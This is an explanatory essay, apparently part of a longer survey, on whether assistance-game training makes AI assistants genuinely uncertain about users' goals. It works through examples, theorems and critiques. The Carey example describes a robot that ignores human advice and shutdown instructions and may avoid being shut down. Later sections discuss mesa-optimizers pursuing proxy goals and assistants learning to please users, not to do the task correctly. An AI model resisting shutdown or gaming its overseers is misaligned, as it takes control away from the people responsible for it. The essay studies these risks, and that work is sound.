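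An assistant that reacts to a somewhat richer set of cues could pass both tests of wording. For example, it might ask whenever a name matches two entries in the address book, but not when the user says "send Priya the report" and there are two reports. A good test therefore includes kinds of ambiguity that never came up in training.

The third change is to raise the stakes. If the document is confidential, sending it to the wrong recipient might give a reward of −9. With q at 0.95, sending it without asking then has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary document. The uncertain assistant should therefore ask about the confidential document and send the ordinary one without asking. Since the assistant does not see its rewards, something in the situation, such as a label on the document, has to indicate the stakes.

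An assistant could also pass this test by asking about every confidential document. To check for this, the user can ask it to send a confidential document to Priya. If the assistant is sure who Priya is, acting is worth 1 however large the penalty for a mistake, so it has no reason to ask. Higher stakes should lead to more questions only when the assistant has some doubt.

Researchers have looked for this kind of pattern in apes. In one task, food is hidden in one of several opaque tubes, and an ape can bend down to look inside before choosing. According to a review by Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, apes look less often when looking takes more effort, but mainly when they have already seen where the food went. Otherwise they keep looking. A learned link between some cue and looking would not predict this difference. The equivalent test for the office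 assistant is to lower the value of asking. If asking is worth only 0.5, the threshold for q falls from 0.9 to 0.75, so the assistant should stop asking when it is 80% sure but still ask when the two Sams are equally likely. Subias and colleagues add that people may also rely on outside cues to judge what they know, so an animal that uses a cue could still be monitoring its own knowledge.

In the test with a changed prior, someone tells the assistant that 95% of documents for a Sam now go to accounting. This raises q from 0.5 to 0.95 and makes acting worth 0.9. An assistant could pass by never asking when it has been given a usual recipient, so it helps to try other figures. At 80%, acting is worth only 0.6 and the assistant should still ask. The assistant also needs to be told about the change or see examples of it. Otherwise it will keep using the old prior, however well it reasons.

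In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) changed the prior and the costs together so that the best policy stayed the same. Someone who had learned that policy by trial and error would have no reason to behave differently after the switch, while someone with separate internal models of the prior and the costs would have to revise both. People's behaviour supported internal models in a timing task but not in one that required adjusting movements to a rotated display. An assistant might be just as inconsistent, so passing this test in one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

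### Adding up weak hints

For the last test in the table, suppose the document contains a column of figures, which is twice as likely if the user means the Sam in accounting. This hint raises q from 1/2 to 2/3. Two independent hints of the same strength raise it to 4/5, three to 8/9, and four to 16/17. With three hints, acting is worth about 0.78, so the assistant should still ask. With four, acting is worth about 0.88, so it should act. If a fifth hint then points to sales, the odds drop back to 8 to 1, and the assistant should ask again.

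An assistant that acts as soon as it has four hints for accounting would get the last case wrong, while one that subtracts the hints against from the hints in favour would get it right. When all the hints are independent and equally strong, this difference is equivalent to a belief about which Sam the user meant, because a difference of n means odds of 2ⁿ to 1. A network that computed the difference would therefore have that belief.

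Hints usually differ in strength, and people can find it hard to allow for this. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* by Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), 26 people guessed the position of a hidden octopus from a cloud of eight dots. The octopus was either black or white, and each colour had its own usual position and its own spread around it. After 900 trials with narrow and medium clouds, the participants began to see a much wider, less reliable cloud as well. A Bayesian reasoner would have relied on it less from the start, but they relied on it about as much as on the medium one. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that one colour was more spread out than the other. These participants did rely less on the wide cloud, though still much more than they should have. Failure to apply what was learned to a new cue can therefore depend partly on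 how well someone understands the task, and this may be true of a language model too.

Neural networks did better in a simpler setting. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small networks to combine two noisy readings of the same quantity. The only feedback was the right answer, and each reading's strength showed how reliable it was. In one experiment, the two readings were always equally reliable during training, but the network still correctly gave more weight to the stronger one when it was later up to five times as strong as the other. After only 50 training examples, the network's error was 10.9% above the lowest possible.

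This result is encouraging because nobody had trained the network to represent probabilities. But Orhan and Ma attribute its success partly to the task, in which the best rule stays the same when both readings become stronger or weaker together, and partly to how this kind of network happens to behave outside its training range. An assistant, by contrast, learns from rewards instead of right answers, and a user's request does not come with a number for its reliability.

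An assistant that reacts to cues could pass any fixed list of tests if it had learned enough cues. Five hints that can each point to accounting, point to sales or be absent give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and three levels of stakes and three priors raise the total to 2,187. A look-up table needs an entry for each combination, while an assistant with a belief needs only the prior, the strength of each hint and the stakes. If an assistant does well on many combinations that it never met in training, it is probably not using a table. Behaviour can never rule out a table entirely, which is one reason researchers also search for beliefs inside networks with probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's activations.

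### Uncertain assistants can ignore people too

An assistant could pass all of these tests and still leave some people with no way to correct it. The robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example has an explicit belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. Yet if it initially assigns more than 2/3 probability to the wrong shape, no human move can stop it from building that shape.

A block at the side raises a starting belief of b in the right shape only to

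2b / (1 + b).

This calculation assumes a perfectly rational human, so more careful play by the human cannot raise the maximum. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the robot cannot become certain of a goal from one move if every good move towards that goal is also a good move towards another goal.

A robot that expects the human to teach has no such ceiling in this example. With a fully rational human, the probability it assigns to the right shape goes to 1 from any starting value above zero. The proof covers games in which the human can signal each goal with a different move without doing worse at the task.

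However, the human may not be teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching with one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour. They proved that the second mistake is never worse than the first in any game where human and robot share a payoff:

1. By definition, the literal robot is the best partner for a human who is not teaching. A robot that expects teaching can do no better with that human.
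2. A human who teaches does so to improve on ordinary behaviour with the literal robot, so this pair does at least as well as the literal robot and the ordinary human.
3. The literal robot with a teaching human therefore does at least as well as the teaching-minded robot with an ordinary human.

Another dataset came from 60 people who showed a route across coloured tiles, some of which could be dangerous. The literal robot was better at working out which colours were safe, even when people were trying to teach, though in that case the difference was not statistically significant.

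Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that expecting to be taught gives people more control, whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. Both sides can be right, as the block example shows. Suppose the human wants the L three times out of four and makes no attempt to teach. The literal robot always finishes the L, so it is right 75% of the time. The robot that expects teaching takes a block at the side as a signal for the other shape. It is always right when the human wants that shape, but a human who wants the L is equally likely to put the next block on top or at the side, so the robot is wrong half the time in that case. Overall it is right 62.5% of the time. The literal robot has the better average, but a person who wants the other shape can do nothing to get it. A high average reward can hide this, so it is worth checking for each goal whether a person could do anything to make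 the assistant serve it.

A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. The robot does not know θ, but the faulty formula makes the action seem worth at least 2 either way, so the robot ignores the human's advice to take the safe alternative and then ignores an instruction to shut down. If θ is 1, the human loses 50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which makes the average loss 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2 from the game, so no way of instructing the robot makes it worth using.

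The proof that a robot should defer in the off-switch game does not cover this case, because it assumes that the robot's belief is correct given the evidence. Carey points out that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. If the robot is programmed to obey every shutdown instruction, the expected reward can be positive. For example, the human can always advise the safe alternative and tell the robot to shut down if it ignores the advice. This earns 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the faulty robot can also prevent people from giving the instruction, which it may do by avoiding the situation in which they could give it.

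## Does earning a high reward require a belief about the human's goal?

Behavioural tests can examine an assistant only after training, but a theoretical argument suggests that training should produce the uncertain assistant. The argument is based on meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. Training in an assistance game is a form of meta-learning, with each goal θ as a separate hidden task.

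Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for networks with memory. The weights of such a network stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a task only through what it remembers of the current episode. Coin tosses make a simple example:

1. The training program draws a hidden θ, here the coin's probability of landing heads. Every value is equally likely.
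2. It tosses the coin repeatedly.
3. Before each toss, the network gives a probability for heads. It sees the earlier tosses but not θ. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many coins.

Coins that favour heads produce most of the training episodes that begin with two heads, so the values of θ in these episodes follow the distribution that Bayes' rule would give after two heads. The third toss lands heads in three quarters of these episodes, so the network's average loss is lowest if it predicts 3/4. In general, the best prediction after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2). A network that learns to make this prediction behaves like a Bayesian reasoner, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Its memory also has to preserve everything about the past that bears on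 the next toss, which for a coin means the counts h and t.

The same sorting happens when the network earns rewards. Suppose the office assistant trains on 600 requests to send a document to Sam, 300 for each of the two Sams. A column of figures appears in 120 of the documents for the Sam in accounting and in 60 of those for the Sam in sales. On these 180 documents, sending to accounting earns an average of (120 − 60)/180, or about 0.33, while asking earns 0.8. Training therefore favours asking, as would a belief that the Sam in accounting is the intended recipient with probability 2/3.

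Training on rewards does add a difficulty, because nobody can show the network the best actions. It has to gather its own experience while its policy is still poor. Ortega and colleagues suggest starting with nearly random actions and reducing the randomness slowly. An assistant that stopped asking questions early in training would see few answers and might never learn to use them.

The argument also requires that the network can represent the best policy and that training fully converges to it, conditions that *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the optimum very strong. They add that the network's behaviour after histories that did not occur in training depends on how it happens to generalize, especially if the episodes are longer than those in training.

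### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks small enough to solve exactly. In ten, a network predicted the next observation from a coin, a three-sided die or a similar random source. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, balancing trying both against playing the one that looked better. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten LSTMs, a standard type of network with memory, for each task.

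For the prediction tasks, the researchers gave a network and the exact Bayesian agent the same observations and measured the difference between their predicted probabilities. For the slot machines, they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. The networks also did well in 30-step episodes, after training on 20-step ones.

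To compare internal states, Mikulik and colleagues used the concept of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that both then move through matching states and give the same outputs. They trained a small additional network to translate the states and checked it on 500 new episodes.

Translating the LSTM's memory into the Bayesian agent's state worked well, but translating in the other direction sometimes gave the wrong outputs. The researchers think this is because the LSTM stored more than it needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the Bayesian agent in the same state, but they may put the LSTM in different states because training doesn't reward it for discarding the order.

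One control result weakens the internal evidence. In the slot-machine tasks, the translation of memory states was often about as accurate for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network stores nearly every history as a different memory state, so a good enough translator can work out the counts. The untrained networks did not act on those counts. Recovering a belief from a network's memory, whether with a translator or a probe, is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that belief.

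The researchers also trained networks without memory, which took a window of recent steps as input. When the window covered the whole episode, these networks did almost as well as the LSTMs in some tasks but not others. So a network can sometimes earn a nearly optimal score without carrying a belief forward from step to step.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce Bayesian behaviour in small problems without anyone building it in. But the hidden quantity was a property of a coin or a slot machine, not another agent's goal. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to implement the best policy, or training may not converge to it. Nobody can run the same comparison on an assistant that builds houses in Minecraft, because the exact Bayesian policy is too hard to compute.

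### A look-up table that earns the same reward

Even a perfectly optimal assistant might have no belief about the human's goal. Suppose every request for a Sam comes with exactly three clues, each independently pointing to the right Sam with probability 2/3. The two Sams are equally likely at the start, and asking is worth 0.5, so the assistant should act only when it is more than 75% sure.

| Clues | Share of requests | Probability of accounting | Best action | Average reward |
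|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accounting | 1/6 | 8/9 | Send to accounting | 0.78 |
| Two for accounting, one for sales | 1/3 | 2/3 | Ask | 0.5 |
| One for accounting, two for sales | 1/3 | 1/3 | Ask | 0.5 |
| Three for sales | 1/6 | 1/9 | Send to sales | 0.78 |

An assistant with a belief about which Sam the human means doubles or halves the odds of the one in accounting with each clue, as in the earlier example with weak hints, and acts once the odds for either Sam exceed 3 to 1. Another assistant uses a table with eight entries, one for each possible sequence of three clues. Training fills in each entry separately with the action that earned the most after that sequence. The two assistants take the same action after every history and both earn 0.593 on average, so more training on such requests cannot favour one over the other.

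The tests described earlier would distinguish the two assistants. The table has no entry for a fourth clue and doesn't change with a new prior. Suppose someone says that 80% of documents now go to accounting. Three clues for sales then make sales only 2/3 likely, so the assistant with a belief asks, while the assistant with the table still sends the document to sales.

A real network is unlikely to store a complete table when there are many histories. Twenty coin tosses can come in 1,048,576 different orders, but there are only 21 possible counts of heads, so keeping counts takes much less storage. By a rough estimate, the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on coins had about 10,000 weights, far too few to store a million unrelated entries.

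Limited capacity does not favour a belief over a simple cue, however, because a rule such as "ask when the user hedges" takes less memory than either a table or a set of counts. In the earlier example with hedging users, the rule lowered average reward by only 0.008, and training may stop before it removes that loss. If users had hedged in every ambiguous training request and in no clear one, the rule would have been exactly Bayes-optimal for that training. The meta-learning argument can therefore rule out cue-driven deference only if the cue fails often enough in training and training comes close enough to the optimum for those failures to matter.

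A network that does track a belief may still be unable to reuse it on other tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe the learned updates as "amortized", meaning that training works them out in advance for one distribution of tasks. In the formula (h + 1)/(t + 2), the 1 and the 2 come from the assumption that every coin bias is equally likely, and training builds this assumption into the network's weights. Another task used coins that landed heads one time in six on average. For those coins, the right prediction after two heads is 3/8. A network trained on the first kind of coin would presumably still predict 3/4, even though it tracked the counts correctly.

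For an assistant, training would encode in the weights both how common each goal was and how the simulated human behaved. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained this way are neutral about ambiguity, meaning that in a new situation they act as if they knew how uncertain to be. A perfectly trained assistant would therefore have no special reason to be cautious with a user unlike any it had met. The paper proposes changes to the training that made agents sensitive to ambiguity in simple decision experiments.

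### What a capable agent's policy must contain

Another group of theorems applies to any agent that performs well enough, however it was trained. These theorems concern what someone could work out about the environment from the agent's policy alone.

Earning a high reward does not require much of a belief about the human's goal if the agent has only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions in each. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one action for each state. A full model of the same environment would need 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

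More goals reveal more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an instruction, which may be a sequence of up to n steps. The agent follows a deterministic policy and sees the full state of its environment. There are finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the rules never change. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its policy determines the probability P of every transition with an error of at most

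√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075.

The proof extracts these probabilities by giving the agent choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can succeed by pulling the lever 50 times with either at most k openings or more than k, but its first action commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at around k = 25, the lever must open the door about half the time. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action.

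This theorem does not cover an assistant, which has to infer its goal instead of receiving it. Richens and colleagues also do not settle what an agent must learn about hidden variables, and they stress that an agent need not plan with the model encoded in its policy.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below 1/2. The extension does not cover the case where θ is the hidden part, because the theorem still requires every state to be reachable from every other, and in an assistance game θ stays fixed for the whole episode. For example, no action leads from a state in which the user wants accounting to one in which the user wants sales.

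The extension also defines success by the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Apart from its first choice, the optimal policy in the proof moves at random. Cifuentes notes that if success depended on observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

An earlier theorem applies better to a hidden goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent whose environment changes while its objective stays the same. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent acts optimally after every change in a certain broad class, its policy determines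 a causal model of all the variables that matter to its objective, including those it cannot see. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the model is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt discuss classification, where a hidden label causes visible features, but they do not discuss another agent's goal. If the label is what the user wants and the features are the user's words, their theorem applies to an assistant that makes a single choice. If this assistant responds optimally to every announced change in what people want and in how they express it, its policy must encode how goals produce words, so it cannot depend on hedging alone.

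The result has demanding conditions, though. It holds for almost all environments, with rare exceptions in which some variable has no effect on the expected reward. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent must know which change has occurred. Its decision also must not affect the environment, so the result doesn't cover an assistant that asks a question and uses the answer. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this last condition. The main obstacle to applying the result is that a high reward in training does not show that an assistant can handle all these changes. An assistant that could handle them would already have passed most of the tests that distinguish beliefs from cues.

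### When must an agent tell two histories apart?

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers the case closest to the assistant's situation. Its theorems allow hidden states and random policies, and assume only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests. Each test is a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions.

Suppose that after one history the event has a probability of 80%, and after another it has a probability of 20%. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it has to bet the same way. It then wins half the time on average, when it could have won 80% of the time, so it loses 37.5% of the achievable success. In general, if the probabilities are at least ½ + γ and at most ½ − γ, and a share s of the tests catches the agent confusing such a pair, its average relative loss is at least

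s × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the loss is at least 3.75%. An agent that loses less than this must distinguish more of these histories. If only 1% of the tests involve such a confusion, the minimum loss falls to 0.375%, so an agent within 1% of the optimum could still confuse them.

A corollary covers hidden "regimes", which are conditions that change the best bet and could include a user's goal. If histories with the same last observation come from different regimes and call for opposite, confident bets, an agent with low enough loss must distinguish those histories. Of these results, this comes closest to requiring an assistant to track someone's goal.

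However, the agent only has to distinguish certain histories, and a look-up table distinguishes all of them. Nayebi shows that agents with vanishing loss must divide up histories in the same way, but only if we also assume that their memories make no unnecessary distinctions. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained apparently made some unnecessary distinctions.

Nayebi also proves that an agent's probabilities can't always be recovered from its bets, even when the bets are perfect, since an agent that is 60% sure and one that is 90% sure bet the same way. To recover the probabilities, the tests must have the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with various known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no loss, the typical error in a recovered probability is at most 0.05. If the average loss is 1%, the bound rises to 0.15.

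Asking the user resembles one of these lotteries because its value is known in advance. If asking is worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the episode, an assistant that sees this value should act only when it is more than 60%, 75% or 90% sure, respectively. Training with varied values would therefore penalize an assistant that asked whenever the user hedged, and push its behaviour to reflect degrees of confidence. But a bigger table with a separate entry for each value could earn the same reward.

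## Why do critics doubt that training yields an uncertain agent, and what is the reply?

Several AI safety researchers doubt that assistance games offer a way to build safe AI with current methods, because an agent can earn the same reward by relying on a belief, a look-up table or a simple cue. Their doubts are about training, so they apply even if the reward is right and the human model is accurate. A better-known objection is that an agent stops deferring once it has learned all it can about the human's goal. That objection is separate because it concerns agents that play the game as the theory says they should.

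### Training as a search over programs

Rohin Shah has worked on both sides of this question. He helped to show that an assistance game with a fixed human is a POMDP, and he later led the study that described an agent following the wrong partner. His argument about assistance games and deep learning has four steps:

1. Each setting of a network's weights is in effect a program. Gradient descent searches through these programs for one that does well on the training objective.
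2. The intelligent thing is the program that comes out, and not the search that found it.
3. To get the safety that assistance games promise, people therefore need the learned program itself to hold uncertainty about what they want, and to reduce it by observing them.
4. Nobody writes the learned program. Training constrains only what it does on the training inputs, and many programs do the same things there. Some of them reason like a player in an assistance game and some do not.

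The first two steps describe language models well enough. The third requires slightly more than people need, since an assistant that asked questions at the right moments in every situation it met would be safe without a belief about what people want. But a look-up table of when to ask has no entries for unfamiliar situations, so such a belief is the most plausible way for an assistant to ask at the right moments in them.

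The fourth step of Shah's argument shows that training does not guarantee an uncertain assistant, but it leaves open how likely one is. Many programs fit the training inputs, and gradient descent finds some more often than others. Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' preferences, so which of several fitting goals an agent learns is not arbitrary.

Shah also has a practical reason for working on other things. Assistance games seem to require explicit probability distributions over a huge space of possible rewards, and he expects powerful AI to arrive before good techniques for handling them. Laidlaw and colleagues have since avoided this problem in Minecraft by having their network predict the type of block at each location separately. With 1,100 locations and ten types, this takes 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. However, separate predictions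 cannot represent how blocks depend on each other. If a roof will be either all wood or all stone, they can give each block a 50% chance of being wood, but they cannot show that the blocks will match.

### What an AI should do, and how to make it do that

Shah considers assistance games and deep learning compatible. He treats assistance games as an answer to the question of what an AI system should do, and deep learning as one way to make the system do it. He and several colleagues have used deep learning to solve assistance games. He now works mostly on how to make systems do what they should, because he considers that question more pressing. He also observes that today's chatbots resemble the assistants in the theory. He counts this as a successful prediction, though he doubts that research on CIRL contributed much to the resemblance.

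Hadfield-Menell, who introduced CIRL, takes a similar view. In 2021 he told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He did not think that designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because inference methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty that matter in a system powerful enough to pose a threat. He thought the theory's use was to show where research was needed, above all in estimating uncertainty about people's goals.

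Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who supervised the CIRL work and is the best-known advocate of assistance games, still argues mainly about what machines should do. In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, a 2026 interview that InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported in Ukrainian, he said that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal. He also regretted introducing the term "alignment", because people take it to mean a one-off process after which a system can be left to run. His argument is a good reason to want machines that can cope with uncertainty about what people want, but it does not explain how to train them.

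Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks with only moderate confidence that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Filan disagrees. He points out that in 2016, building AI around language models would also have required the whole field to change direction, yet research on language models was still relevant to deep learning. He thinks people can use deep learning for assistance games to the extent that they can use it for anything.

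Filan is right that researchers can train networks on these games, since several groups have. But he concedes Shah's point in his qualification. If nobody can choose which program a network learns when it is rewarded for reaching a coin, the same is true when it is rewarded for helping a person.

### Is there a place for uncertainty in the training loop?

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a short debate between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Alexander's summary, the critics' first complaint is that gradient descent just strengthens whatever led to good results, and there is no natural point in that process to insert uncertainty about goals.

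Nobody knows how to put any chosen concept into a network, so the difficulty isn't specific to uncertainty. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that should make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. Such an AI would look at some snow and make paperclips from then on. But if snow is white in every training episode, an AI that makes paperclips without looking gets at least as much reward.

Russell replied that the complaint holds only for systems based purely on deep learning. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, is one of the "old-fashioned search-tree players". Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while ordinary code, with the rules of the game written in, simulates the moves and compares them. Future AI might also combine learned and programmed parts, either because the combination works better or because designers choose it for safety.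 Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the new reasoning models already do this, combining a language model with classical algorithms that search through many possible lines of thought. Even if he is right, such a search doesn't include a probability distribution over what the user wants unless somebody adds one.

A hybrid version of the office assistant shows how much Russell's reply achieves. A network reads each request and outputs q, the probability that the more likely Sam is the intended recipient. Ordinary code then uses q to compare the value of sending the document with the value of asking. This gives uncertainty an explicit role in the decision, which gradient descent did not. If sending the document to the wrong Sam becomes more harmful, a programmer can change one number to make the assistant ask more often, without retraining the network.

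But q still comes from a network, and the network may have learned to respond to hedging instead of checking the address book. It would then give each Sam 50% when the user hedges and give one of them 99% when the user does not. Even if the code did its arithmetic correctly, the agent would defer because the user hedged, since its explicit belief would itself be a reaction to that cue.

Training the network directly on predictions helps somewhat. Suppose its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right Sam. When the two Sams are equally likely, assigning 99% to one of them gives an average loss of about 2.3, because the loss is 4.6 whenever that guess is wrong. Assigning 50% to each gives 0.69. The penalty for overconfidence is therefore large, but only 1% of requests in the earlier training mix were ambiguous and in plain wording, so the extra loss averages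 only 0.016 over all requests.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests combining a programmed search with a model that learns to predict the training objective directly. This removes some sources of wrong goals, because training then favours accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one would have led to good actions. The paper adds that the training data still do not determine what the model will predict in new situations. AssistanceZero takes this approach, with a network that learns to predict θ and a search that uses the predictions.

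### Yudkowsky's two bars

Yudkowsky partly accepted Russell's point. He agreed that people can train powerful systems that appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, if the training is at least as varied and demanding as the situations the systems face later. He then described two standards that such systems have not yet met.

One reason critics doubt that training yields an uncertain agent is that learning by gradient descent may have stranger results than an old-fashioned search with the same goal. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero combine the two approaches, and MuZero also learns a model of the game. Nobody knows whether the good behaviour of such systems would survive in a general intelligence that builds other AIs.

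The other obstacle is making a goal refer to objects in the world. A programmer can write a loss function over a webcam image, and the system will try to produce the right image. Nobody knows how to make its goal the actual paperclips in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky allows that human judges might help if the system could not fool or overpower them and could learn from the limited number of judgements people can give. Even then, the approach might work only if later situations were similar enough to training.

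An assistance game meets the second requirement during training, because the training program has access to θ and can check any prediction of it. With a real user, the program has only what the user says or does. This makes little difference if a document is sent to the wrong Sam, because the user will probably find out. But if code has a bug that the user never notices, a network trained on the user's reactions would learn to predict whether the user is satisfied, not whether the code works.

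Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the simulated approach to language models. One language model would play a user with a written task, the assistant would chat with it, and another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. In programming, the judge could be a set of tests that the simulated user cannot see, so an assistant that merely fooled the user would earn little reward. The researchers expect the reward to encourage clarifying questions, since many tasks would not fit into one or two messages.

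Training would probably encourage the agent to ask questions, but it would do so whenever asking increased reward with the simulated user. The outline has no component that predicts the goal, so Shah's fourth step fully applies to it.

Russell also replied to the charge that learning human values only moves the problem up a level, because someone must still specify how to learn them. He said that trying to find the square root of a trillion-digit number in one's head is hopeless, but writing down a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves.

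The analogy works for a programmed learner, but in deep learning nobody writes down the algorithm. A network trained on the square roots of numbers below a million might compute roots, or it might use a good approximation that fails on larger numbers, and there would be no proof to show which.

### The inner alignment problem

Hubinger and colleagues stated this problem in general terms. They distinguished outer alignment, the match between a training objective and what people want, from inner alignment, the match between that objective and the goal the trained system pursues. An assistance game with the right reward and an accurate model of the human would solve outer alignment but leave inner alignment unsolved.

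Their main concern is a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches among possible actions for those that score well on some objective inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta". Training chooses the weights w, and the network's internal objective then determines its policy π:

w* = argmax over w of E[O_base(π_w)], where π_w = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | w)].

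Training compares networks only by how their policies score on the training objective, O_base, so it cannot distinguish between two internal objectives (O_mesa) that produce the same policy.

One of their examples is a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward depends on the lamp being lit, and in training only the button lights it. A network that values button presses and one that values light will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives after the delay, so the training data are enough to show that it comes from the lamp. But training may not use this information, because it selects networks by their output, which is the same for both.

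Questions could have the same role in an assistance game as the button. If every answer in training is informative, an assistant that values getting an answer will ask the same questions as one that values finding out the user's goal. A user who replies "whatever you think" would satisfy the first assistant but leave the second as uncertain about the goal as before.

Which internal goal is likelier? Hubinger and colleagues offer reasons on both sides. In favour of working things out on the spot, they give a simple model in which training has P bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the set of options. It faces N different tasks that each need a separate policy. Producing a network that can apply x bits of its own to the task at hand costs f(x), and training spreads the rest over the N tasks, so the total for each task is

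(P − f(x))/N + x.

For illustration, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With 2 tasks, the best x is 1, so the network supplies only 1 of the 50.5 bits that each task gets. With 10 tasks it supplies 5 of 12.5, and with 20 tasks it supplies all 10. If each human goal counts as a task, a game with many goals should favour an assistant that works out what to do during the episode over one with a fixed habit for each goal. The model's assumptions are crude, as the paper presenting it acknowledges, and it does not predict what the network will optimize for.

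On the other hand, training can reduce the computation a network needs by building in proxies that usually serve the objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. "Ask when the user sounds confused" is a similar proxy. Complex environments offer more such proxies, and using them there saves more computation.

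Critics also suspect that a network learns proxies before it learns the real objective. Understanding how the proxies relate to that objective doesn't help the network until it can pursue the proxies competently. If so, an assistant might begin by deferring in response to cues and learn to track the user's goal later, or training might end before it learns to.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls its own work "still only speculative" in its conclusion. Experiments have since shown that agents learn proxy goals in small games. Those experiments did not need to establish that the agents were optimizers. Cue-driven deference does not require an optimizer either, since an agent can respond to the cue by reflex.

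Some defenders of assistance games reply that any sufficiently capable agent must model its own uncertainty, however it was built, because an agent that ignores what it does not know makes avoidable mistakes. The theorems about capable agents give this some support. But an agent needs to model its uncertainty only about things that matter to its own goal. A highly capable assistant whose goal is to question everyone who sounds confused will be very careful in judging who sounds confused. It has a reason to be careful about what people want only if it already has the right goal.

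### Reward is not the optimization target

Turner argued in 2022 that training an assistant to maximize the human's reward does not imply that the assistant will try to maximize it, and that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimizes for. In the simple update rule for training an assistant, the reward Gₜ multiplies a gradient, so it determines how strongly each action changes the weights. Turner compares it to a learning rate that varies with each piece of data.

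Suppose a robot earns reward for putting away trash in a blue room. Training strengthens the computations that led it to put the trash away. Few people would expect the robot to want blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to want reward. He also rejects the reply that training selects for high reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

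This argument counts against both optimists and pessimists. The assistant's goals depend on which computations were active when it earned its rewards. An assistance-game reward therefore does not imply that the assistant will care about θ, pursue its reward signal for its own sake, or settle on any particular proxy.

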